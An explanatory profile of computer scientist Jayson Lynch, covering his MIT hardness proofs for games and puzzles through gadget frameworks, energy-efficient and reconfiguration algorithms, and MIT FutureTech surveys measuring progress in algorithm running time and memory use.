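# Jayson Lynch: from the complexity of games to measuring progress in algorithms and AI

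## Where did Jayson Lynch train and work before MIT FutureTech?

Jayson Lynch is a research scientist in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Head of Algorithms in FutureTech, a CSAIL group under Neil Thompson that studies progress in computing. Two staff pages, MIT CSAIL's *Jayson Lynch* and MIT FutureTech's *Team*, list these titles. Before FutureTech, Lynch studied at MIT for twelve years and spent a period at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Most of Lynch's work from those years is theory, and much of it is about which problems no computer can solve quickly.

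### Degrees at MIT

Lynch earned three degrees at MIT, a B.S. in 2013, an M.Eng. in 2015 and a Ph.D. in computer science in September 2020. Erik Demaine, an MIT professor who works on algorithms and the mathematics of games and puzzles, supervised the doctorate and sat on the thesis committee with two other complexity theorists, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams. The thesis, *A Framework for Proving the Computational Intractability of Motion Planning Problems* (Lynch, 2020), is about why many games and puzzles are hard for computers. In the acknowledgments, Lynch thanks Demaine for a collaboration that began when Lynch was an undergraduate, and thanks friends and colleagues for the last twelve years at MIT, which suggests Lynch arrived in about 2008.

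Much of that work grew out of a new graduate course on hardness proofs that Demaine taught in the autumn of 2014, with Sarah Eisenstat and Lynch as teaching assistants. On the course page, MIT CSAIL's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014), Demaine pitched it to people who want to know "when to give up the search for efficient algorithms". The course required no background in complexity theory, though some is useful for understanding the rest of Lynch's career.

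### What it means for a problem to be hard

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by how its running time and memory use grow with the size of the input, n. An algorithm that compares every item in a list with every other takes about n² steps, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. An algorithm that tries every subset of the list takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra item doubles the work. For 60 items, the first algorithm needs about 3,600 steps and the second about 10¹⁸, which would take some 36 years at a billion steps a second. Memory use grows in a similar way. For example, a table of the distances between each pair of n towns has n² entries.

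The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Finding the shortest route between two towns on a map is in P. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because a computer can check a finished grid quickly even if filling it in takes much longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program can decide whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses on an n-by-n board by playing out every possible game in turn. This takes enormously long, but the program only has to remember the current game, which has at most n² moves. P lies inside NP, and NP lies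 inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that all three differ, though nobody has proved it.

A reduction translates one problem into another, which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. Suppose a host wants to pick k guests who are all strangers to one another. If the host reverses every entry in the record of who knows whom, the task becomes finding k guests who all know one another. Any fast program for that task would therefore solve the first as well.

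A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. The guest problem is NP-complete (with k as part of the input), so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. PSPACE-completeness is defined the same way for PSPACE, and the board game Ricochet Robots, on boards of any size, is PSPACE-complete. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, whether or not it is in NP itself.

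### Open problems as coursework

Most of the work in a hardness proof is inventing the translation, and students in Demaine's course practised this together. Thirty-seven students enrolled, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Course Overview*. Besides the lectures, they could attend a weekly two-hour session to work together on unsolved problems. Demaine had run similar sessions in earlier courses, and they had led to publishable results. He said, "Silence is the worst thing for solving problems." A research-oriented final project counted for half the grade.

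Many of the students kept meeting after the term ended. MIT CSAIL's *Research from 6.890 2014* lists the resulting research through 2020, including seven papers that Lynch co-authored. One extends an older proof that Tetris is NP-hard, covering versions of the game with pieces of k squares for every k from two upwards. Others deal with Mario Kart, losing on purpose at checkers, cutting up one shape to make another, and the Japanese pencil puzzle Tatamibari. Two of the seven introduced the theory that became Lynch's doctoral thesis.

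### Charging algorithms for the bits they erase

Lynch also worked on a project unrelated to games in those years. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), Demaine, Lynch, Geronimo Mirano and Nirvan Tyagi asked how much energy an algorithm physically has to use. Tyagi had spent 2014–15 designing a compiler for energy-efficient algorithms in an undergraduate project under Demaine, according to MIT SuperUROP's *Nirvan Tyagi*.

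The starting point is the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 20 °C that is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is tiny, but ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs may have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which. The number of computations a processor performs per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Demaine and colleagues estimated that if that pace held, chips would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years.

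The only way around the limit is reversible computation, in which the inputs can always be recovered from the outputs. Theorists had long known that any computation has a reversible version, but the general methods for constructing one square the memory or make the running time exponential, depending on the model of computation. Storing intermediate results only delays erasing them, because a computer's memory is finite.

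Demaine and colleagues proposed a model that lets algorithms erase bits but counts the energy this uses. Each operation uses energy equal to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. Replacing a with a + b while keeping b uses no energy, because subtracting b recovers a. Overwriting a word of w bits uses w units. A program must also restore the memory to its original state, apart from a copy of the output, so it cannot avoid the energy of erasing intermediate data by leaving that data in memory. The total energy of a computation can range from zero to w times the number of steps. Without reversibility, energy is running time multiplied by a constant, which they argue is why algorithm designers had never made it a standard measure alongside time and space.

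Their analysis of finding the shortest route between every two of V points in a network shows what the new measure can detect. A standard method keeps a V-by-V table of distances and improves it over about log₂ V rounds, each of which takes on the order of V³ steps. The usual version erases on the order of wV³ log V bits. A fully reversible version erases none but needs about log V times the memory. Their semi-reversible version matches the usual one in time and memory, up to constant factors, and erases only about wV² log V bits, a saving of a factor of V, or roughly a thousandfold on a network of a thousand points. One can read the formula as one discarded table per round, whereas the usual version discards a word at nearly every step.

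The Floyd–Warshall method solves the same shortest-route problem, but its fully reversible form needs V³ words of memory instead of V². Breadth-first search has a reversible form that needs at most a constant factor more time and memory.

These savings remain theoretical until someone builds hardware that can achieve them, and Demaine and colleagues acknowledge that erasure is only one of many ways a chip loses energy. In the project summary, Tyagi made the bolder forecast that energy in this sense would become the dominating cost in computers within 10 to 20 years of 2015. Demaine and colleagues presented the paper at a theory conference in January 2016, and a companion paper covered the programming language and the compiler.

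### Waterloo

Lynch gave a seminar at the University of Waterloo on 21 February 2020, while still a PhD candidate. The biography in the seminar notice, University of Waterloo's *Motion Planning with Local Interaction* (2020), mentions reversible algorithms and work on caches and parallel computing as well as the thesis topic. Papers from 2022 list Waterloo as Lynch's affiliation, and one gives a Waterloo email address. These affiliations don't establish when Lynch worked there, and no available source gives the post's title, dates or supervisor.

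Two of the papers with that affiliation are about reconfiguration, the study of how to turn one arrangement into another by small permitted steps. Anna Lubiw of Waterloo co-authored both. Both list their authors alphabetically, as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* does, so the order of names doesn't indicate who led the work.

The earlier one began before the period for which the affiliation can be confirmed. In *Hardness of Token Swapping on Trees*, Aichholzer, Demaine and colleagues (2021) studied a puzzle played on a network with one labelled token at every point. Each move swaps the two tokens at the ends of a link, and the aim is to bring every token to its assigned place in as few swaps as possible. On a line of three points, exchanging the two end tokens takes three swaps because both have to pass the middle one. The tokens might stand for robots or shipping containers in a space so full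 that one can move only if another makes way.

Earlier researchers had shown that the puzzle is NP-complete on networks in general. Whether this also holds on trees, which are networks without loops, had been an open question for over thirty years, and two other groups had conjectured that it does. Lynch, Vassilevska Williams and seven coauthors proved that the puzzle is NP-complete on trees. They proved the same for the parallel version, where many swaps can happen in one round and the aim is to use the fewest rounds.

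The proof starts from another hard problem, which is to decide whether some swaps can be removed from a fixed list of swaps between the centre of a star and its arms so that the rest produce a target arrangement. If some tokens' moves don't count towards the total, translating this problem into token swapping takes a couple of pages, because the total is the same however many swaps are kept. When every swap counts, the total varies from solution to solution, and the proof has to rule out using that variation to reach the required total without solving the original problem. The most natural fix, replacing each token whose moves count with a long chain of tokens, had a subtle counterexample. Adding "padding" tokens to block stray movement solved the problem, in a proof of around thirty pages.

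Three groups had independently found fast approximation algorithms (in 1989, 1995 and 2015) that never use more than twice the minimum number of swaps, and nobody had found one with a better guarantee. Aichholzer and colleagues showed that none of the three can guarantee a factor below two. They also showed that any algorithm that can, if one exists, must sometimes move a token away from its shortest path by a distance that grows almost in proportion to the size of the tree.

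The second paper, from June 2022, has ten authors, including Therese Biedl, also of Waterloo. It is about trees made by joining n points, no three in a line, with n − 1 straight segments that don't cross. A flip replaces one segment with another so that the result is still a tree without crossings. The problem is to find how many flips are needed, in the worst case, to turn one such tree into another on the same points. David Avis and Komei Fukuda had shown in 1996 that 2n − 4 flips are always enough, and a later group had found pairs of trees that need about 1.5n − 5.

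*Reconfiguration of Non-crossing Spanning Trees* (Aichholzer, Ballinger and colleagues, 2022) gave an algorithm that needs at most 2n − 3 flips, one more than the old bound. The algorithm is useful in two special cases, where it needs only 1.5n − 2 flips. One of the trees is a path in both cases. In the first, the points are in convex position, meaning that a rubber band stretched around them would touch every one. In the second, the path is monotone, meaning that it always advances in one direction.

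The algorithm sorts the points by height and works in two phases.

1. It flips one tree until only the topmost point lacks an edge going up, and the other until only the lowest point lacks an edge going down. Each flip repairs one point. No point of a tree can lack both kinds of edge, so a counting argument shows that, with the right choice of which tree to treat which way, n − 2 flips are enough.
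2. It turns one of these trees into the other in at most n − 1 flips, each of which trades an edge of the first for an edge of the second. Describing this is easy, and the difficulty is in proving that no crossing ever appears on the way.

Together that makes 2n − 3 flips. A path that climbs steadily already satisfies both conditions of the first phase, so only the other tree has to be changed. This takes at most n/2 − 1 flips in whichever of the two directions needs fewer. With the n − 1 flips of the second phase, the total is at most 1.5n − 2.

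The authors also conjectured that, for trees on points in convex position, edges shared by the two trees never need to move. The corresponding claim is false for token swapping on trees, where the shortest solution sometimes has to move a token that is already in its final position, and the NP-hardness proof depends on this. They proved the conjecture for edges on the outer boundary, and a computer search confirmed all of it for up to ten points. Using the same program, they found that for 6 to 12 points in convex position the worst case is exactly 1.5n − 4, rounded down.

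In 2023, another group conjectured that 1.5n flips are always enough for points in convex position. *Flipping Non-Crossing Spanning Trees* (Bjerkevik, Kleist and colleagues, 2024) disproved this with pairs of trees that need about 14/9 n (1.56n) flips. It also lowered the upper bound for convex position from about 1.95n to 5/3 n − 3. The 2022 result for paths still holds because the new examples don't involve paths. For points in any position, the upper bound is still 2n − 4, which dates from 1996.

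Bjerkevik and colleagues also settled a question that the 2022 paper had left open, showing that n − 2 is the smallest number of flips within which a single well-chosen tree can reach all the others. The new half of the proof takes three lines. It compares any tree with the star that joins one of the tree's single-edge points to all the other points. The two share only one edge, so the other n − 2 have to change.

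While at Waterloo, Lynch also co-wrote an early paper on AI, *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* (2021), which reports 81% accuracy on questions from university mathematics courses. Codex, an OpenAI language model with extra training on computer code, wrote a program for each question, and running the program produced the answer. GPT-3, a language model that answered in text, scored 18.8% unaided and 30.8% with worked examples and step-by-step prompting.

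*Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) argues that Sympy, a software package for symbolic algebra, does the solving, and that the network only translates the word problem into instructions for it. In most cases the prompt was the question plus a stock phrase such as "Use sympy". That got 71% of the answers, and adding similar solved examples got another 10%. The critique also notes that the test covered only introductory courses, which leave out much of university mathematics. Both objections are fair criticisms of the original paper's title, which gives all the credit to "a neural network". The comparison with GPT-3 still holds, because it measures how much a language model gains when it can use a program to do the algebra.

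## What did Lynch's doctoral thesis prove about games and puzzles?

Lynch's thesis gives a general method for proving the hardness of games in which a character has to find a way through a world that changes as the character moves. Lynch lists eleven video games newly proved PSPACE-hard with this method, meaning that they are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Five are Super Mario games and three are Zelda games.

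Earlier researchers had mostly built such proofs one game at a time. Hendrickson (2026) tells the history in *Simpler hardness proofs via gadget frameworks*. In 1999 Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick studied a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. They made a few small components out of its blocks, including a door, and assembled them into a working model of a computer. In two other papers, researchers made similar components in other games and repeated the assembly each time. Researchers then seem to have forgotten the door until Giovanni Viglietta reinvented it for the game Lemmings some fifteen years later. In 2010 Michal Forišek had published general rules, such as that a platform game with long falls and doors that open is NP-hard, but he did not define terms like "opening doors" precisely.

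Exact definitions allow one theorem to cover many games. To prove a new game hard, a researcher then only has to build one component in that game and show how to connect copies of it.

### Gadgets and reachability

Lynch calls the components gadgets. A gadget is a small piece of an environment with entrances, exits and states, and its state changes only when an agent passes through it. To specify a gadget, you list its locations (the entrances and exits), its states and its transitions. Each transition has the form (state, entrance) → (new state, exit). When the gadget is in the first state, an agent can enter at that entrance and leave at that exit, which puts the gadget in the new state.

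A system of gadgets is a set of gadgets, each in some starting state, with corridors between their locations. An agent walks the corridors freely, and crossing one gadget never changes another. Reachability is the question of whether the agent can get from a start location to a goal location.

The locking 2-toggle, a gadget that many of the proofs rely on, has two tunnels side by side and three states:

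| State | What the agent can do | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Go down the left tunnel | Left used |
| Neutral | Go down the right tunnel | Right used |
| Left used | Go back up the left tunnel | Neutral |
| Right used | Go back up the right tunnel | Neutral |

Going down one tunnel therefore locks the other until the agent comes back the same way. A network of n such gadgets has 3ⁿ combinations of states, and a solution may have to pass through an enormous number of them. A program searching for a solution needs little memory, though, because it only has to track the agent's location and the current state of each gadget, so reachability is always in PSPACE. It is harder to determine which gadgets make it PSPACE-complete.

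### From two states to any number

The work grew out of an open-problem session in Demaine's 2014 course. In *Computational Complexity of Motion Planning of a Robot through Simple Gadgets* (2018), Demaine, Grosof, Lynch and Mikhail Rudoy settled the question for a small family of gadgets. These gadgets have two states, and the agent can always undo a crossing immediately and never has a choice of exits. With these restrictions, only three kinds of tunnel are of interest. A tripwire is always passable and switches the gadget's state, a lock is passable in one state only, and a toggle is a one-way tunnel that reverses direction after each use.

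Crossing a pair of locks never changes the state, while crossing a pair of tripwires changes it without affecting which crossings are possible. The other four pairings can be laid out in the plane in nine ways, each of which is enough on its own to make reachability PSPACE-complete.

The proof works by simulation, which means wiring gadgets together so that, from outside, the network behaves exactly like another gadget. Demaine and colleagues showed that each of the nine can simulate a pair of toggles pointing in opposite directions. From copies of that pair they built more and more powerful gadgets, until they could encode logical formulas that are PSPACE-complete to evaluate. One of these gadgets was a crossover, which lets two corridors cross without letting the agent turn from one into the other. Flat games need crossovers, which are often the most difficult part to construct. They applied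 this work to Zelda: Oracle of Seasons, proving that its rotating "spinners" are PSPACE-complete to navigate.

Hendrickson then joined Demaine and Lynch to extend the result to three states. They soon handled most three-state gadgets with two tunnels by simulation, but a few remained unsolved, including the locking 2-toggle. Hendrickson later proved that no network of locking 2-toggles can simulate the ordinary pair of toggles, so the 2018 method could not have worked on it. Hendrickson instead found a new reduction from Constraint Logic, an older problem about reversing arrows in a network while obeying a rule at every junction. Hendrickson also showed that a far larger class of gadgets can simulate the locking 2-toggle.

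*Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch, 2020) extended the result to gadgets with any number of states. The complexity depends on whether the gadget has interacting tunnels, meaning that crossing one tunnel can change whether the agent can cross another. If a reversible gadget of the 2018 kind has them, reachability is PSPACE-complete.

If the tunnels don't interact, the problem is easy. If a route to the goal visits some place twice, the agent can skip the loop in between, since leaving out those crossings doesn't affect any tunnel needed later. Repeating this gives a route that never visits a place twice, and finding one is no harder than finding a way through a fixed map of one-way streets. That problem is in NL, a class inside P whose problems need very little memory, in this case only enough to store a few positions on the map at a time.

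### What a full dichotomy is

Lynch gives a full dichotomy for gadgets that an agent can cross only a limited number of times. With one player, each such gadget makes reachability either NP-complete or no harder than NL, and a simple test determines which. Reachability is always in NP because a solution can't contain more crossings than the gadgets have states in total, and a computer can check a list of that length quickly. The test is slightly more complicated than the one for undoable gadgets, but it again depends mostly on whether the gadget has interacting tunnels.

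Combining several easy gadgets doesn't produce a hard problem either. Demaine and colleagues found this surprising because Constraint Logic proofs had always needed more than one kind of junction.

The thesis also covers games with other numbers of players. With no players, the agent moves like a train whose route depends entirely on the points, which change as it passes. Two players race to their own goals, taking turns. In the team version each player sees only the gadgets next to their own location. Lynch's table gives the greatest difficulty possible in each case:

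| Players | Limited number of moves | Unlimited moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Teams | NEXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

P-complete problems are the hardest in P. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXPTIME contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time. No algorithm can answer every case of an undecidable problem. "Limited" means that the number of moves grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

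For most of the classes Lynch studied, a gadget either reaches the level in the table or is no harder than an ordinary map. More players make it easier to reach the top level. In limited games for two players or teams, a passage that collapses after one use is enough to reach it, even though it has no second tunnel to interact with.

For the version without players, Ani, Demaine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Trains, Games, and Complexity* that train networks in the factory-building game Factorio are PSPACE-complete. But the exact difficulty is unknown for networks built from one of the simplest railway switches, which sends trains alternately left and right. That problem can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt.

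The complexity also depends on the goal. Lynch also asks whether the agent can leave every gadget in a specified state. This problem is PSPACE-complete for one gadget whose reachability problem is in NL, and in P for another whose reachability problem is NP-complete.

### How one door proves a game hard

Most of the video game results rely on a gadget called the self-closing door. Its tunnel shuts after the agent passes through, and a button or a second tunnel reopens it. A symmetric version has two tunnels, exactly one of which is open at any time, and using the open one shuts it and opens the other. *Walking through Doors is Hard, even without Staircases* (Bosboom, Demaine and colleagues, 2020), which Lynch co-authored and which is part of the thesis, proved that reachability with any of these doors is PSPACE-complete, even in the plane.

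They did it by showing that doors can simulate any gadget. They place one door for each state of the target gadget, and only the current state's door is open. For each transition from state s to state t, they lay a path through the self-closing tunnel of door s and then through the opening tunnel of door t. The agent can take this path only if the gadget is in state s, and taking it shuts door s and opens door t. Some of these doors need many tunnels, so they build those doors from ordinary ones. They also build a crossover from doors.

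Bosboom and colleagues apply the theorem to Super Mario Galaxy, where the player tries to collect a Power Star and touching "dark matter" kills Mario. They design a room with two routes, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and a switch that reverses gravity.

1. Gravity starts out pointing down. Mario enters at 1 through a one-way wall and meets a pit of dark matter. The only way past it is to hit the switch, after which he can leave at 2.
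2. Gravity now points up. Anyone who tries the route from 1 to 2 again lands on dark matter, but the route from 3 to 4 has become safe.
3. Going from 3 to 4 means hitting the switch again, which closes that route and reopens the one from 1 to 2.

The room is therefore a symmetric self-closing door. Given any network of such doors, a designer can build one room per door, join the rooms with corridors and put the star at the goal. Mario can collect the star exactly when the agent can reach the goal in the network, so the game is PSPACE-hard.

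The same theorem shortens older proofs. The proofs for Lemmings, Donkey Kong Country and Super Mario Bros. each included a crossover, which turns out to be unnecessary. Other researchers now use the doors as well. *Celeste is PSPACE-hard* (2022) applies them to a platform game and notes that building any one door is enough. *Puzznic is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) applies them to a block puzzle. Puzznic is only NP-complete without its moving blocks, which make a self-closing door possible.

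Lynch's thesis left one case open. An ordinary door has separate tunnels for opening it, closing it and walking through it, and in the plane their order around the edge matters. For one order, Lynch could prove only NP-hardness. A revised version of the paper by Bosboom and colleagues settles this case with a network of ten doors, found by computer search. The agent gets through the network by making 28 crossings in a fixed order.

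### What these proofs don't show

All of these results are about levels of unlimited size. The Super Mario Galaxy theorem assumes "no galaxy size limits", and the one for Super Mario 3D World also removes the time limit. The results show that, unless P equals PSPACE, no program can quickly decide whether a level can be completed for every level that someone could build from the same parts. They don't establish how hard Nintendo's own levels are, for people or for computers. The levels in the proofs can also be odd. In the proof for Super Mario Galaxy 2, a raft floats on a thin layer of water on top of lava, which the authors call unrealistic.

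Limiting the shape of the levels often doesn't make them easier. *Hardness of Traversing Gadget Systems with Small Bandwidth*, a 2025 paper by Demaine, Diomidova, Lynch and colleagues, studies long, narrow networks. It describes a gadget with four states and eight locations that acts as one cell of a computer's memory tape. When copies of the gadget are lined up in a row, the agent moving along them acts as the machine's read–write head, so traversing even this narrow network is PSPACE-complete. Many games on a grid therefore stay hard in a strip of fixed height. Gadgets with a limited number of crossings are an exception, and the paper gives an algorithm for them that is fast when the network is narrow. The gadget framework has also been used outside games, including in proofs about robot swarms and computing with DNA.

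### Lynch and Hendrickson

In the thesis, Lynch names fourteen people whose ideas and writing appear in it and singles out Hendrickson, who co-wrote almost all the papers behind it. Lynch "would not be surprised if a plurality of the proofs" were mainly Hendrickson's. Hendrickson likewise reports being responsible for both the central reduction and the main simulation in the 2020 paper.

Hendrickson finished a doctorate under Demaine in May 2026, with a thesis on five such frameworks. In the acknowledgments, Hendrickson thanks Lynch for the introduction to gadgets and to research in theoretical computer science more broadly. Lynch thus co-wrote most of the main papers on the framework and also brought in Hendrickson, who went on to do much of the work.

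### Pushing blocks

The framework's most difficult test so far is a family of puzzles called Push. A robot on a grid has to reach a goal square, and it can push blocks but not pull them. In Push-1 it can push one block at a time, and Push-1F adds fixed walls. The moves in Push-1F are the same as in Sokoban, but in Sokoban the player has to put the boxes in given places, which gives someone designing a proof much more control.

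*Pushing Blocks via Checkable Gadgets* (Ani, Chung and colleagues, 2024) proved that Push-1F is PSPACE-complete. Lynch, Demaine and Hendrickson were among the authors. The proof was difficult because the robot can break the gadgets. For example, a one-way passage may work only while its block stays out of the corners. If the robot pushes the block into a corner, it can then walk through in both directions.

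The authors let the robot break gadgets, but before it can reach the goal, it has to make a final tour through every gadget, along paths that are passable only if the gadget is intact. They called these checkable gadgets. The same paper shows that the fixed walls are unnecessary if the robot can push two or more blocks at once.

That left Push-1, introduced in 1999 and known to be NP-hard since 2000. A two-by-two square of blocks can never move, so a designer can still build walls, but they must be two squares thick. The central gadget of the Push-1F proof is too tightly packed to fit walls that thick.

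Two groups independently solved the problem in August 2025, posting preprints five days apart. *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets* (DeStefano and Liang, 2025) extends the framework to let the robot push blocks from one gadget into another. On its final tour, the robot must push spare blocks into each gadget's main room. If it misplaced a block earlier, the spare blocks don't fit and the robot gets stuck.

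Several of their early designs failed because of moves they had overlooked, so they wrote a program, Gadgeteer, to check the gadgets. It explores every position the robot can reach in an arrangement of blocks, works out every possible sequence of entrances and exits, and tests whether these are exactly the sequences the intended gadget allows. They used it to verify a self-closing door made only of movable blocks, and the proof then followed from the theorem about doors.

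Lynch, Demaine, Hendrickson and three co-authors give the other proof in *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (Brunner, Chung et al., 2025). They start from Constraint Logic instead of doors, and first prove that it is hard to decide whether the robot can leave the gadgets in a required arrangement, as in Sokoban. They then use a general conversion, again with a final tour, to turn this into a question about whether the robot can reach a square.

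One puzzle in the family remains unsolved, Push-\*, in which the robot can push a row of any length. With fixed walls, it is PSPACE-complete. Without them, researchers have proved only that it is NP-hard. DeStefano and Liang report a conjecture that it is NP-complete, which would make it easier than Push-1 even though the robot is stronger. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof that settles the question.

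## What is Lynch's role at MIT FutureTech, and what do its surveys of algorithms show?

FutureTech combines computer science and economics to study what drives progress in computing and how that progress affects science and prosperity. Neil Thompson, whose doctorate is in business and public policy, founded the group in 2019 and directs it. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Neil Thompson*, the group has raised over $25 million and grown to more than 110 researchers. MIT FutureTech's *About* lists the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Accenture and IBM among its funders.

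Lynch is the Head of Algorithms and one of five people MIT CSAIL names as the group's leads. No staff page gives a starting date. The best evidence is a master's thesis from May 2023, *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023), which names Lynch as joint supervisor and as a research scientist at CSAIL. Papers from 2022 still gave Waterloo as Lynch's affiliation, so Lynch probably moved in the year or so before the thesis.

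FutureTech's surveys measure algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computing resources needed for the same result, apart from better hardware.

### Running times and their limits

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence came from a single kind of problem. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tested the claim on 113 problem families that textbook authors had considered important. Each family contains all the known algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting by comparison. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware. Just under half the families hardly improved, while 14% gained more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone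 replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one.

Progress in algorithms has slowed since the 1970s. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, examined whether lower bounds explain this. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain running time. For example, n items can come in n! orders, and a comparison has only two outcomes, so sorting by comparison needs at least about n log n comparisons. Merge sort achieves this, up to a constant factor, so no comparison sort can be asymptotically faster.

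Liu found that 64% of the 113 families had reached their lower bound, and that another 15% had less than a factor of n left to gain. Some of these bounds depend on unproved conjectures. The bound for edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, relies on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers believe. Lynch later joined Liu, Sherry, Thompson and William Kuszmaul on a 2023 working paper about the same question.

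### Counting memory

Processors have sped up faster than memory, so they often sit idle waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) asked how much improvements in algorithms have helped. The paper grew out of Rome's thesis. Rome did the analysis, worked out many of the memory requirements with three fellow students, and credits Lynch with helping on every part of the project, including checking the proofs.

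The survey covers more than 800 algorithms in 118 problem families. Sherry and Thompson had identified 113 of the families, and the team added five after clearing up ambiguities in the classification. Nobody had published an analysis of memory use for 638 of the algorithms, so the team derived one for each. They left out randomised, approximate, parallel, distributed and quantum algorithms, which researchers judge by different measures. They also left out problems with no exact right answer, such as generating an image with a given texture.

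For each algorithm they counted only auxiliary space, the memory it needs beyond its input and output. Every algorithm in a family has the same input and output, so counting those would obscure the differences between algorithms. The unit is usually a word of about log n bits, which is enough to store a position in the input. An algorithm's total covers all the memory from the lowest to the highest cell it writes to, including cells it skips.

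The team then sorted the algorithms into eight classes by how their memory use grows: constant, logarithmic, linear, n log n, quadratic, cubic, more than cubic, and exponential. Algorithms that fall between two classes usually go into the higher one, so n^2.5 counts as cubic.

To calculate a yearly rate of improvement, they compare a family's first algorithm with its best:

yearly improvement = (words the first needs ÷ words the best needs)^(1/t) − 1

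Here t is the number of years between the two algorithms, not counting any before 1940. Suppose memory use falls from n² words to n over 20 years. At n = one million, the ratio is 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶. Its twentieth root is about 2, so the improvement is about 100% a year. The same change is an improvement of 41% a year at n = one thousand and 182% at n = one billion, which is why the survey gives separate results for each size.

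### Few families improved, but those that did improved a lot

Only about 20% of the families improved. For comparison, Rome and colleagues estimate that the access speed of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, has risen by 3% a year since 2000 and its capacity by 24% a year. Every family that improved did so faster than DRAM access speed, and most also improved faster than DRAM capacity.

Beating 3% a year is easy by this measure. At n = one million, an improvement from n² to n would exceed that rate even if it took 460 years, and would exceed 24% a year if it took 64 years. The calculation also stops at the year of the best algorithm, so later decades without progress don't lower the rate. A more informative result is that in nearly 80% of algorithm families, no later algorithm uses less memory than the first.

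One reason is that many had little room to improve. In 84% of families, the most memory-efficient algorithm needs linear auxiliary space or less, while only 39% have a running time that low. In the other families, a computer can run out of space quickly as inputs grow. With quadratic memory use, an input of 64,000 items takes up 32 gigabytes. About 4% of families need exponential memory, where an input of size 37 can fill a one-terabyte drive.

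Another reason may be that researchers have neglected memory use. Only 14% of the papers that introduced these algorithms analysed it, and later work covered another 9%. The share has risen to nearly a third for algorithms from the 2010s. Rome and colleagues identify ten families where they expect progress once researchers turn to them. In each, the most memory-efficient algorithm uses more than linear space but less than the best running time would allow.

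### Choosing between time and memory

In 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, and this share has grown by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. In the maximum subarray problem, this tradeoff between time and memory appeared and later disappeared. The task is to find which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5.

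Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and soon had a method that takes about n² steps. In 1978 Michael Shamos cut this to about n log n. His algorithm splits the list in half, solves each half the same way, and then checks the runs that cross the middle. It stores about log n unfinished pieces at once, so it uses slightly more memory than the best earlier method. Programmers had to choose between speed and memory until 1982, when Kadane found an algorithm that goes through the list once and stores two numbers: the largest sum of a run ending at the current item, and the largest sum found so far. It takes about n steps and a constant amount of memory, and no later algorithm has improved on either.

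The choice in 1978 must have been easy, because for a million numbers Shamos's algorithm was roughly 50,000 times faster than Grenander's, though it had to keep track of about twenty unfinished pieces. The 17% figure includes trade-offs of any size, so some current ones may be just as lopsided.

Programmers can look up algorithms for a particular problem on the group's public website, Algorithm Wiki. Its *Main Page* sorts problem families by field, from bioinformatics to robotics, and lists the conjectures that some lower bounds depend on.

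### How far to trust the percentages

All these rates ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 100n steps counts the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson checked whether this matters for running times by reconstructing the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families. The improvements were nearly the same with constants as without. But the cases that are hardest to reconstruct may have the largest constants. To Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, nobody has implemented the asymptotically fastest methods for multiplying matrices, because the constants are so huge. Rome and colleagues report no similar check for memory.

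A program that uses less memory also doesn't necessarily fetch data less often, since it can read the same cell many times. Rome and colleagues acknowledge this, but still suggest that for the 20% of families that improved, algorithms did more than hardware to reduce delays from memory access. The comparison with DRAM capacity is sounder, because it compares two amounts of memory. Needing less memory can still speed up a program indirectly, by letting more of its data fit in the processor's cache, which is much faster than DRAM.

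The surveys may also become outdated faster now that AI systems are finding new algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. The problem had been open for decades, and they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Yet Sherry and Thompson's formula would show almost no improvement, because the best earlier deterministic algorithms were slower than linear by a factor of at most about four for any network a computer could store.

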